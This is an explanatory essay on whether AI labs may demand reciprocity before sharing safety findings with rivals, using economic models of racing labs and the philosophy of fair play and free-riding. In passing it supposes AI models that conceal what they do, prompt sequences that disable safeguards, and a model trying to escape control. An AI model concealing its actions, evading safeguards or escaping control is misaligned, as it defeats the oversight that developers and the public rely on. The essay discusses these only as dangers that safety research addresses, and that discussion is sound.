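# May an AI lab demand reciprocity before sharing safety research with rivals?

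## The question, its terms and an example with three labs

Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also research how to keep those systems from causing harm. They test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways an attacker could get past the safeguards, and work on training methods that make models behave more reliably. Much of what one company (or "lab", as the field calls them) learns from this research would be useful to its competitors, who build similar systems and face similar dangers. Labs publish some of it, share some privately, and keep some to themselves.

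Suppose a lab has paid for a year's work on a test that detects when a model is concealing what it does. A rival's models also conceal what they do, but the rival has no such test. It has used other labs' safety research for years without sharing any of its own. The first lab could share the test now. May it ask for something in return first? If the rival refuses, may the lab withhold the test?

These questions assume that labs have some moral duty to share safety research. People dispute this, but a lab with no such duty could set whatever terms it liked, and demanding reciprocity would raise no moral problem. If we grant the duty for the sake of argument, the remaining question is which conditions a lab may place on fulfilling it.

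Labs have discussed cooperating on safety for years. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) described safety as a collective action problem, in which competitive pressure could lead every company to invest too little, and argued that companies cooperate more readily when they trust their competitors to reciprocate. This predicts how companies will behave but leaves open whether a company may stop cooperating if it gets nothing back. The discussion has recently become more pressing. OpenAI is working on safety measures with its top competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

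### What a lab can share, and what it can ask for

A safety finding is anything a lab has learned that would help another lab make its AI systems less dangerous. It is either a hazard warning or a safety method. A hazard warning identifies a specific danger in what a rival is building or running, such as a sequence of prompts that disables the safeguards on its current model. A safety method is a technique, tool or test that the rival would otherwise have to develop, such as the test for concealment above.

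The legal scholar Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, draws a similar line between "incident sharing", the disclosure of safety incidents and near-misses, and "information sharing", the exchange of alignment methods, evaluation metrics and best practices. He expects incident sharing to keep labs from repeating one another's mistakes, and information sharing to save them redundant work and raise safety across the industry. These categories roughly match warnings and methods, but an incident at one lab is a warning to another only if the other's systems have the same weakness. In practice, labs often share both kinds together. The *Progress Update* of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several of the largest developers belong, lists both security vulnerabilities and "enhanced safety protocols" among the things its members have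 shared with one another.

Demanding reciprocity would affect warnings and methods differently. A warning is usually short and easy to send, and it loses much of its value if it comes late. A method may take weeks of engineers' time to hand over and may give away a commercial lead, but a rival that has to wait for it can try to develop its own.

Under a reciprocity condition, a lab shares research only if the recipient gives something comparable in return. The return could be payment, with the rival buying or licensing the finding. Payment compensates the lab for its costs and is possible even for a rival with no research worth having, but it adds no new safety findings.

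A lab could instead ask for a finding in exchange for a finding. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a similar exchange in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news summary of that report, lists the terms under discussion. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have tested the other's models for weaknesses and potential dangers. Each would have had access to the other's released models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. The companies planned to swap access and testing effort, so neither could know beforehand whether it would get as many useful findings as it gave.

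Lastly, the lab could ask the rival to join a common scheme, in which every member contributes under shared rules and can use what the others contribute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes one such scheme, a March 2025 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A member may send a warning to one lab and receive its benefit from another. Felstead thinks that direct dealings between two labs allow deeper collaboration and binding commitments, whereas an intermediary such as the Forum is suited to high-level principles, joint policy work and some information sharing.

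"Comparable" can refer to the worth of a lab's findings or to the effort behind them. A small lab may put as large a share of its staff into safety as a big one and still have little to offer, so whether its return is comparable depends on which meaning is used.

### Why the condition has to come before publication

Whether a lab can set conditions on sharing a finding depends on what sort of good the finding is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes two properties economists use to classify goods. A good is rivalrous if one person's consumption leaves less for others, and excludable if it is possible to prevent people from consuming it. Food is both. A film in a cinema is excludable but not rivalrous until the seats run out, and economists call this a club good. Fish stocks are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep people from fishing them. Street lighting is neither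 rivalrous nor excludable, which makes it a public good.

A safety finding is non-rival in its use for safety, because another lab can run a test for concealment on its own models without making the test work any less well at the lab that invented it. But if customers prefer the lab with the safer product, part of the finding's commercial value depends on rivals not having it, and sharing destroys that part. Sharing also takes work, since somebody has to write up the method, take out the trade secrets and answer the recipient's questions. Safety findings can therefore be non-rival and still lack "joint supply", which means that supplying one more consumer costs the supplier nothing. *The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists joint supply among eight features that writers have used to define public goods.

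A finding is excludable only until it is published. While a lab keeps it secret, or shares it in confidence with one partner, the lab can shut others out, as a cinema can with a film. Once the lab publishes, anyone can read the finding, including a rival that has never shared anything. The lab then has nothing left to withhold, so it can request reciprocity but can't enforce it. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, not just the competitors a lab may have in mind, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of three racing labs. Gan is writing about findings that make models more capable, but the point also applies to safety findings.

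The line is not perfectly sharp, because excludability depends on technology, law and the cost of enforcement as well as on the good itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods notes that once someone has had an idea, it is difficult to keep from others unless a patent protects it. A patent might let a lab publish a method and still charge for its use, but it would do little for a hazard warning, since a rival has the benefit as soon as it reads the warning. Warnings are hard to trade even in private, because describing one to a rival often reveals most of it. Secrets also leak, and a rival may make the same finding independently, so a lab can count on excluding others only for a time.

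### Free-riding and partial compliance

Free-riding is benefiting from contributions that are a burden to others, without contributing oneself. The philosopher Juvshik, who applied the idea to AI companies in 2023, illustrates it with a city's subway. Everyone gains if all pay a small amount towards it, but each person gains a little more if only the others pay. Cullity names three circumstances that invite free-riding. Each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute, a member who contributes is likely to lose more than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on the others' decisions. These circumstances may lead everyone to withhold their contribution, so that the good is never produced. That is a free-rider problem, but nobody is free-riding, because there is no benefit to take.

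Cullity argues that people can free-ride on any collectively produced good they can get without having helped to produce it, even if it is not a public good, one from which nobody can be excluded. A tax-funded health service could turn away non-payers, but people can still use it while evading the taxes that pay for it. Labs that share findings privately can also choose who receives them, whereas the builders of a lighthouse traditionally could not stop passing ships from using its light. A lab can therefore take findings and give none only while the others let it.

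Partial compliance occurs when some of those who share a duty do not do their part. Philosophers then ask how much the others must do compared with their fair share, which is what each would have to do if everyone complied. The slack is the portion that the non-compliers leave undone. Non-compliance and free-riding often occur together, but they are different failings. A lab that neither shares its findings nor uses anyone else's leaves slack but does not free-ride. A non-reciprocating rival is a lab that uses others' safety findings over a long period and shares none of its own, so it does both.

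### Labs A, B and C

An example with three invented labs and invented figures illustrates these ideas. Labs A, B and C each have a year's worth of safety findings, warnings and methods, which they can share as a package with the other two. Sharing a package costs the sender $50m per recipient, in staff time and lost lead. Each package a lab receives from a rival is worth $80m to it. The example leaves out the money already spent on the research, because a lab has spent that whether it shares or not.

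If all three labs share with both rivals, each pays $100m, receives findings worth $160m and gains $60m. If C receives findings but shares none, A and B each pay $100m but receive only each other's findings, worth $80m, so each loses $20m. C pays nothing and gains $160m. A and B could instead share only with each other. Each would then pay $50m, receive findings worth $80m and gain $30m.

| Who shares (gain or loss in $m) | A | B | C | All three |
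|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every lab with both rivals | +60 | +60 | +60 | +180 |
| A and B with both rivals, C with nobody | −20 | −20 | +160 | +120 |
| A and B with each other only | +30 | +30 | 0 | +60 |

A lab gets no direct benefit from the findings it shares. Within a single year, then, each lab is $100m better off if it shares with nobody, whatever the other two do. But if all three keep their findings to themselves, each ends with zero instead of the $60m it would have had if all three had shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. A lab does best when it is the only one that does not share ($160m), and worst when it is the only one that does (a loss of $100m).

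According to OpenAI's 2019 discussion, cooperation depends partly on a company's "exposure", the harm it suffers if another does not cooperate, and on the "advantage" it would gain by not cooperating. In the example, C's refusal costs A and B $80m each compared with full sharing, and it brings C an extra $100m. Both figures are larger than the $60m that each lab gains when all cooperate, which makes the arrangement fragile.

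The last two rows of the table show that A and B are each $50m better off if they end C's free ride by shutting it out. But the three labs together are $60m worse off, because C loses findings worth $160m to it while A and B save $100m between them.

The figures also leave out what A gains if C's systems become less dangerous and what everyone outside the three labs gains. Another simplification is that the labs are equals, so there is never any doubt about what counts as a comparable return.

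### Two claims to keep apart

Someone who defends A and B for cutting C off usually says both that C is acting unfairly and that A and B may therefore withhold their findings from it.

C acts unfairly even if it harms nobody. Cullity reports the common explanation, which is that free riders claim a privilege while relying on others not to claim it too. C can take $160m a year only because A and B do not behave as C does. Philosophers have built a principle of fair play on this idea, which is that those who benefit from others' sacrifices in a cooperative scheme owe their own fair share of the sacrifice.

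Even if C acts unfairly, it takes a further argument to show that A and B may withhold research from it. Cullity points to a similar gap in debates about the authority of the state. A village threatened by tigers proposes to build a fence, and one villager refuses to help collect the wood, though the fence will protect him too. He behaves unreasonably, but it does not follow that the others may force him to work. Perhaps they should build the fence without him and think less of him. Withholding a finding is milder than using force, so in that respect A and B have less to justify than the villagers would. But force would affect only the villager, while withholding a warning from C leaves its users in danger, along with anyone else its systems could harm, and none of these people has taken anything from A or B.

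One can therefore hold that C acts unfairly and that A must still send the warning. A might also be free to withhold it even if C has wronged no one, either because sharing would burden A more than the duty can require or because the threat of exclusion would lead C to share.

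## What a lab gains and loses by giving a rival a safety finding

Under the principle of fair play, C owes something for A's findings because A made a sacrifice to provide them. Whether A made a sacrifice depends partly on how much A gains when C's systems become less dangerous, which the example with three labs left out. If that gain is large enough, A should share with C out of self-interest, and C has no loss to compensate for.

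### When sharing pays without a return

A catastrophe, in what follows, is an accident or loss of control so severe that it would ruin every lab, including those that did nothing to cause it. Gan builds this into his model of three racing labs, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to earn. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn make the same point about their own economic model of the race, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not that firm brought it about. A lab therefore has its own money riding on its rivals' safety. Sharing pays without any return if

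(cut in the chance of catastrophe) × (the lab's own stake) > (cost of sharing).

A lab's stake is what it would lose in a catastrophe, which for a company is mostly its own value. Suppose A's stake is $500bn and sharing a finding with C costs A $50m, as before. A breaks even if sharing the finding cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Everyone outside the labs also has a stake, shown in the table as $10tn.

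| Cut in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) | Worth to A | Worth to the public | A's gain or loss from sharing at a cost of $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $500m | $10bn | +$450m |
| 0.01 | $50m | $1bn | 0 |
| 0.002 | $10m | $200m | −$40m |
| 0.0004 | $2m | $40m | −$48m |

With a cut of 0.1 points, A ends up $450m ahead even if C never sends anything back. In the earlier example, each lab did best by sharing with nobody, whatever the others did, but here A does better by sharing. A would also struggle to convince C that it would withhold the finding, since it would be giving up $500m worth of safety to save $50m.

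With a cut of 0.002 points, A loses $40m by sharing while the public gains $200m. Anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.01 points, sharing leaves A worse off but is worth more to the public than it costs A. This is the only range where a duty to share would require A to do something it would not do anyway, so it is also where A has the strongest case for demanding something in return. C could often afford to meet that demand. If the package is worth $80m to C in direct use, C could cover A's $40m loss and still gain $40m. The range is probably wider than the table suggests, because $10tn, less than a tenth of what the world economy produces in a year, is a low figure for a disaster on this scale.

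To estimate the cut in risk, A has to multiply several guesses. Suppose C's systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, using the finding would remove a twentieth of that risk, and there is a one-in-five chance that C will use the finding and would not have made it in time on its own. The cut is then 1% × 1/20 × 1/5, or 0.01 percentage points, and A exactly breaks even.

Nobody can estimate the danger this precisely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, and a 75% estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for labs developing at full speed. Even so, the test is useful for judging labs whose leaders take these figures seriously. If the total danger is 5%, the break-even cut is one five-hundredth of it, and a substantial finding could well reduce the danger by that much if a rival uses it. A lab that would rather not share can always reply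 that the rival will ignore the finding, which is hard to disprove. Smaller labs also need a larger cut to break even. With a stake of $20bn and the same $50m cost, it is 0.25 percentage points.

The cost estimate may be further off than the danger estimate. In Gan's calibration, arriving a month late lowers a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5%, just by reducing its odds of winning the market. At that rate, a lab with $500bn at stake would lose about $3bn if writing up a method and explaining it to a rival delayed its own development by a week. The break-even cut would rise from 0.01 to about 0.6 points. Gan chose the rate to make the labs in his model race as hard as he had assumed they do, so it is not an estimate of what a month is worth to a real lab. But it suggests that lost time could matter far more than salaries. The 0.01-point figure is more plausible for hazard warnings, because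 a warning that takes an afternoon to write delays nobody.

### One lab's discovery and the least careful lab's mistakes

How much a finding cuts the danger depends partly on who receives it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew attention to two alternatives to economists' traditional assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, which tends to happen when there is one overwhelmingly important prize that anybody's effort might secure. The amount of a weakest-link good depends only on the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. If three labs make efforts of 9, 9 and 2, the sum is 20, the best shot is 9 and the weakest link is 2.

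Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot good. Once A has a working test for concealment, B and C don't need to invent one. Protection from catastrophe is closer to a weakest-link good, because the care A and B take does little to protect anyone if C loses control of its system.

If A's method raises C's level of care from 2 to 5, protection for all three labs also rises from 2 to 5, but giving the same method to B, which is already at 9, leaves protection at 2. A therefore has the most to gain from sharing with the least careful lab, which may well have no research to offer in exchange. In that case, a reciprocity condition would exclude C, the lab whose improvement is worth most to A, provided that C would have used the method.

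Weakest-link and best-shot goods also invite different amounts of free-riding. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short of the right amount by less for a weakest-link good, and by more for a best-shot good, than in the standard case, where contributions are added together. Someone who contributes too little to a weakest-link good lowers the total for themselves too, whereas everyone would rather someone else provided a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with participants who contributed one after another, and their results strongly confirmed the prediction.

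This suggests that C will be tempted to leave the research to A but will have its own reasons to apply what A finds. That is encouraging for A, but it assumes that C minds a catastrophe about as much as the other labs do and has nothing to gain by skimping on safety. A lab in a race does gain time by skimping.

Real cases are rarely pure. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses softer versions, called weaker-link and better-shot goods, with dike building among the examples. Gan's model is also a softer case. In it, the danger to the industry is the average of the danger at each lab, so care at any lab does some good, but not very much if only one lab takes it. When one of the three labs in the model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two slow down only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the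 same cut, it would fall to 6%. These figures concern speed rather than safety research, but they show why a lab cannot protect itself by its own care alone.

### Commercial reasons for keeping findings private

A lab that shares a safety finding gives up a selling point, since businesses want AI models that follow instructions and don't leak confidential data. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind of answers those people prefer, came out of work on making models do what people want. It then helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. A lab can't give a rival the safety benefit of a method like that without also giving it the commercial benefit.

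A lab that publishes a test in which its model behaved alarmingly may attract bad press and the attention of regulators, while a competitor that found the same thing and kept quiet does not. Sharing the result privately avoids most of this, unless the recipient leaks it or mentions it to customers. Some safety research stays private for more mundane reasons, for example because the people who would write it up have moved on to the next project.

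Other commercial considerations favour sharing. Serious failures are rare, so customers have trouble telling which lab's models are safer, and a scandal at C may put them off all AI products, including A's. Customers also have little reason to pay A extra for a lower chance of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would reach them whichever lab they bought from. That kind of safety lead is hard to sell, so A gives up little by sharing it. A can, however, sell a method that prevents the everyday failures its customers notice.

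Labs can't always share what they know about catastrophic dangers and keep what they know about everyday ones, because often one method deals with both. For example, a technique that stops a model from using computing power without permission saves the customer money, and it also guards against a model that is trying to escape control. In such cases A has the most to gain in safety if C uses the method, but also the most commercial advantage to lose by sharing it.

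### Whether giving findings away reduces research

A has already spent the money on its past research, but it can still decide against its next project. Suppose a new method would cost A $120m to develop, and would be worth $90m to A in safer systems and another $60m as an advantage over B and C. A would gain $30m by developing the method and keeping it. If A expects to have to give it away, it would lose the $60m advantage and end up $30m worse off, so it doesn't develop the method, and B and C get nothing either. If B and C paid A $40m between them, or gave it findings worth that much, the project would be worthwhile again.

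This is a better economic argument for a reciprocity condition than the complaint that A has already paid. It resembles the usual case for patents, which encourage invention by giving inventors a temporary right to charge. It fits safety methods that a lab plans and budgets for better than hazard warnings, which often come from tests that a lab runs on its own models anyway and is unlikely to stop running because it may have to share the results. The argument is also weaker when A benefits from C's use of the method. If that use would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $500m to A, so the prospect of sharing is itself a reason to start the project.

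Firms that share information about computer security face a similar choice. The US federal government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which firms tell one another about vulnerabilities and about ways to prevent, detect and repair breaches. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) and *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) analysed the economics of such sharing. If one firm reports a flaw that another would have spent $10m looking for, the second can save the money and be just as secure, so a fall in security spending would not by itself show that sharing had made firms less secure. Spending might also rise, if the report shows the second firm where further work would be worthwhile. Sharing does harm when firms leave security work undone because each expects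 the others to do it.

AI labs have a reason to share that ordinary firms mostly lack. A break-in at one bank hurts mainly that bank and its customers, while a catastrophe at one AI lab would ruin its rivals too. It is an open question how far labs would cut safety research if they had to give the results away, and models of capability research are a poor guide. In Gan's calibration, labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research when being first helps them win the market, and 0.33% when it doesn't. But they cut back that far because capability research also endangers them, whereas safety research makes them safer.

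### Whether recipients turn safety into speed

C might use the extra safety from a finding to move faster, as a driver with better brakes may take corners at higher speed. Economists call this risk compensation. The analysis so far is based on the assumption that a finding makes C's systems safer and that C otherwise carries on as before.

In Gan's model, labs choose how much computing power to devote to capability research. Going faster brings a lab closer to winning the market but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. Each lab speeds up until the extra danger to itself outweighs the gain. Gan then supposes that each month of safety research adds more knowledge. Delay now removes less danger, while the gain from being first is unchanged, so the labs go faster.

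| Productivity of safety research, compared with the baseline | Chance of catastrophe if labs keep their speed | Chance of catastrophe once labs speed up | Part of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% | 29% |

When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the labs raise the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%. In the last row, that share reaches 95%, the most the model allows, so the labs cannot lose any more of the gain by moving computing power to capability research.

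On these figures, risk compensation cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. A would break even with a cut of 0.01 points if C kept its speed, but with risk compensation it would need about 0.014 or 0.015. That makes sharing somewhat less attractive without changing the general picture. However, the figures come from a working paper and rest on assumed parameters, including the 75% starting point. Gan also models a permanent rise in the productivity of safety research at all three labs at once, which is a little different from A giving a finding to C. He does model labs that publish findings, but those findings are about capabilities. He notes that publishing safety findings would have different effects but does not calculate them.

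Risk compensation can also do much worse than cancel part of the safety gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. As the states learn more, they can deploy more powerful versions, or deploy a given version more safely. Each must decide whether to deploy now, and whether to use its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity because it is higher the more a state dreads its rival's victory.

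In one example, where enmity is 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, and neither does if the chance is above about 20%. Suppose safety researchers lower the chance from 21% to 16%. Each deployment is now safer, but two states that had been holding back go ahead, so the race as a whole is more likely to end in disaster than before. Once the states are deploying their most powerful versions at every stage, any further safety gain does reduce the danger.

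This differs from Gan's result because his labs adjust their speed by degrees, and going faster offsets part of the safety gain. The states in the other model choose whether to deploy at all, so a small safety improvement can be enough to make them deploy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* states in its abstract that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

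Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to hold back a safety result until the research has gone far enough to reduce the danger substantially. In other cases, researchers might do more good by improving a less powerful version of the technology, so that states choose it over the dangerous one. The advice changes when enmity between states is higher, because states that dread losing will deploy their most powerful versions anyway, so making those versions safer is clearly beneficial.

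The paper is about weapons and great powers, although it mentions that technology companies face similar pressures. If its reasoning carries over to labs, A should ask what C is doing now. If C already releases its most capable models as soon as they are ready, a safety method from A will probably reduce the danger. If C is holding a model back because it can't make it safe enough, a method that solves half the problem could lead C to release the model. A hazard warning is less likely to backfire this way, because C learns that its system is more dangerous than it had thought, which is a reason to wait.

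Sharing may also help C catch up, since C saves the time it would have spent on its own safety research. A counts this as a loss, but it isn't always a danger to everyone else. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a desperate state that is behind may gamble on deploying early if its technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning. If it catches up, it becomes more careful. But where enmity is only moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning, catching up makes a disaster more likely.

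### Sharing in exchange for restraint

If C might use A's finding to speed up, A could ask C not to. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, studies a similar bargain between a leader and a laggard in a technology race. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. In return, the laggard stops its own research. The leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets a stream of technology without having to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is trying anything new. If either breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

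Their main precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with nuclear weapons helped others with civilian nuclear technology, and the others promised not to build weapons. The IAEA in the title is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps share that technical knowledge and make civilian facilities safer.

The bargain does not always work. When the rewards of winning are high, the laggard has to be far enough behind to prefer the deal to racing, but close enough that the leader wants to keep it out of the race. In one example, the two could agree only when the laggard was exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

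Sharing technology can keep a laggard out of the race even when paying it to stay out would fail. Payments give the laggard no new technology, so it falls further behind until the leader has no reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the money and races. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard stays close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

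This bargain appeals to labs because C could offer restraint even if it had no findings and little money. Restraint would also deal with the problem in Gan's table. If the recipients of a 25% improvement agreed to keep their current speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% and stay there. A could ask C not to use a safety method as grounds for releasing a more powerful model sooner, without needing C to leave the race.

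Whether labs could make such a deal is much less certain. Stafford and Trager model states and technology in general, and leave out spending on safety. Companies that agree on how fast to develop their products may breach competition law. In Gan's model, labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to slow down, because each would gain by speeding up again.

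## What a lab that uses a rival's findings owes in return

If C promised A something in return for A's findings, C owes what it promised. Usually, though, C has used the findings without promising anything, and A says afterwards that C ought to give something back. A then has to appeal to the principle of fair play, under which a lab can owe a contribution that it never agreed to make.

### The conditions for a debt

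According to Simmons's *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the principle of fair play its first concise statement in 1955. Hart held that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit what each may do, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same from anyone who has benefited. In a 1964 essay, *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play*, John Rawls added that the scheme must be just and that only those who have accepted its benefits owe anything under it. He kept the principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although by then he no longer thought it explained why citizens should obey the law.

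With some later refinements, these accounts come to five conditions:

1. There is a cooperative scheme, in which several parties act together for a common purpose.
2. Its members make real sacrifices to keep it going.
3. The user gains more from the scheme than its own contribution would cost.
4. The user has accepted the benefit and not merely received it.
5. The scheme divides its burdens fairly.

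Rawls also assumed that a scheme produces its benefits only if nearly everyone cooperates. Simmons drops this assumption. He imagines a neighbourhood that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. A resident who waters anyway still treats the others unfairly. By the same reasoning, C can't excuse itself by saying that A and B manage well without its findings.

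Simmons also does not think the whole scheme has to be just. In his view, members owe contributions in proportion to the benefits the scheme allots them. If a forum gave its best findings to its two largest members and left C with old ones, C would owe less than they do but would still owe something.

Hart's principle applies equally to sharing findings, although he wrote about limits on what people may do rather than things they must hand over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides free-rider problems into "constraint" cases, where people must hold back from something, and "resource contribution" cases, where they must put something in. Sharing findings is a resource contribution, while a promise not to use them to speed up would be a constraint.

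### Benefits nobody asked for

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, some neighbours find a public address system and draw up a rota giving each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. After 138 days it is the turn of a resident who has sometimes opened his window and enjoyed the broadcasts, but who would rather have had neither the entertainment nor the day's work. Nozick thought the resident need not take his turn. He argued that people can't give others benefits they didn't ask for and then demand payment, and that nobody owes a contribution to a scheme without having consented to it.

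The example is persuasive partly because the broadcasts are worth so little to this man. Nozick himself suggested that a defender of the principle should at least require the benefit to exceed the cost of contributing. Simmons adds that a fair share need not be equal, so the reluctant listener might owe an hour of broadcasting and an enthusiast a day and a half.

But Simmons's main reply is that the man has not accepted a benefit. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer, the victim has benefited, but nobody would say he accepted the benefit. Simmons argues that to accept a benefit, a person must try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly.

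Someone can also accept a benefit without consenting to the scheme that provides it. Simmons describes a man called Jones, whose neighbours vote to dig a well because their piped water has turned yellow. Jones denounces the plan and refuses to contribute. Once the well is working, he goes there every night and takes water home. He never consented, but he went out of his way to get the benefit, so he owes his share.

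Nozick's broadcasts are what Simmons calls an "open" benefit, because a resident can avoid them only by staying indoors with the windows shut. If the neighbours had rented a hall and put on shows there, the benefit would have been "readily available", and anyone who went would have accepted it. Safety findings are readily available, since no lab has to read a paper or run a test. But when other labs use those findings, the resulting drop in the risk of catastrophe is an open benefit.

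Simmons thinks that people rarely accept open benefits, because to do so they would have to know that a cooperative scheme provides them and think them worth what they must give up in return. He applies this to Willie, who likes living in a tidy neighbourhood but leaves the gardening to others, and would prefer an ugly neighbourhood to giving up his weekends. The neighbours call Willie a free rider. But a salesman who works in the same streets all day enjoys them just as much, and nobody would tell the salesman to help with the gardening. Simmons concludes that Willie owes nothing either.

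Other philosophers find this too lenient. *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (Klosko 1987) points out that Nozick's examples all involve goods people could easily do without. Suppose instead that hostile neighbours have announced that they will massacre everyone in a small territory, and the inhabitants organise compulsory military service. Someone who would rather carry on as usual never asked for this protection and can't avoid benefiting from it, but he still owes his service. Klosko holds that people can owe contributions for an unavoidable benefit if it is indispensable to an acceptable life, clearly worth the burden to the community as a whole, and fairly distributed. He adds that a hopeless defence creates no such duty, so the citizens of Melos, facing an Athenian force they could not resist, did not owe it to one another to fight.

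Richard Arneson had already extended the principle to unavoidable benefits in 1982. His extension applies only if the organisers could not have won people's cooperation by offering contributors something extra, a condition that matters for labs.

Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, starts from the idea that free riders claim a privilege while relying on others not to claim it. A passenger who doesn't pay her bus fare does this, even if the bus would have run anyway. He argues that it makes no difference whether a person sought the benefit. If all but one of the fishermen on a polluted lake agree to stop polluting it and help clean it up, the one who refuses hasn't sought the benefit, but he still relies on the others' willingness to contribute while exempting himself.

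Cullity needs some other way to rule out Nozick's examples. He supposes that enterprising elves repair the shoes he has left outside his door and send him a bill. If he had to pay it, everyone would have to pay for every unrequested benefit that was worth its price, and the commercial chaos would leave practically everyone worse off. He therefore excludes any demand that would leave practically everyone worse off if people honoured all similar demands. A demand from the lake's fishermen passes this test, because fishermen generally gain if each makes a fair sacrifice to keep the lake clean.

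Local customs can change what someone owes. Cullity thinks that if leaving shoes outside is a town's accepted way of asking for repairs, a newcomer who leaves his out must pay for their repair even if he didn't know the custom.

### Four ways to benefit from a rival's findings

C may benefit from A's research by reading a published paper, asking A for an unpublished method, or belonging to a sharing forum. C may also be safer just because A's research has made B safer. The table shows how the five conditions apply to these cases.

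| | C reads A's paper | C asks for A's method and gets it | C takes from a forum and gives nothing | C is safer because B is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative scheme | Usually none | Only if A and others pool methods | Yes | Yes, if A and B share with each other |
| Sacrifice | Often small | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit worth more than C's contribution | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Only if the danger falls a good deal |
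| Acceptance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fair division of burdens | Nothing to divide | Depends on what A asks | Depends on the rules | Depends on what A and B ask |
| Debt of fair play | No | Only within a scheme | Yes | Disputed, probably not |

The forum is the clearest case of a lab owing something in return, because its members act together to make one another's systems safer and each gives something up when it shares. In the example with three labs, C takes findings worth $160m and would have to spend only $100m to share its own. If the membership terms require C to contribute and it doesn't, it also breaks its word, but it would owe something even without that requirement. Hart held that the obligation is to the cooperating members, so C may owe B a finding even if every finding it has used came from A.

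Even if C joined the forum with good intentions, it acts unfairly if it then lets its lawyers put off every contribution. In an example of Cullity's, a passenger boards a bus expecting to pay, sees no conductor, and decides to keep her money. She is as unfair as someone who planned not to pay. C also can't justify its failure to contribute by objecting to how the forum works while it goes on collecting findings. In another of Cullity's examples, a member of a holiday time-share can't take his holiday and then refuse to pay because the scheme overcharges other people.

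When C asks A for a method, C has certainly accepted a benefit that cost A $50m to provide, but there may be no scheme. If A and B already pool their methods on the understanding that everyone who draws on the pool adds to it, C is in Jones's position at the well. If A is dealing with C alone, either A stated terms, which C agreed to by taking the method, or A stated none and did C a favour.

Favours call for some return, though under a looser principle. If a man drives his friend to the airport, she might later collect his post while he is away. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, suggests that fair play probably doesn't govern simple exchanges like this, and that the friends have good reason not to compare the two efforts too closely. Rival companies aren't friends, so they are likely to disagree about what a favour was worth. A would do better to say what it wants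 in return before handing over the method.

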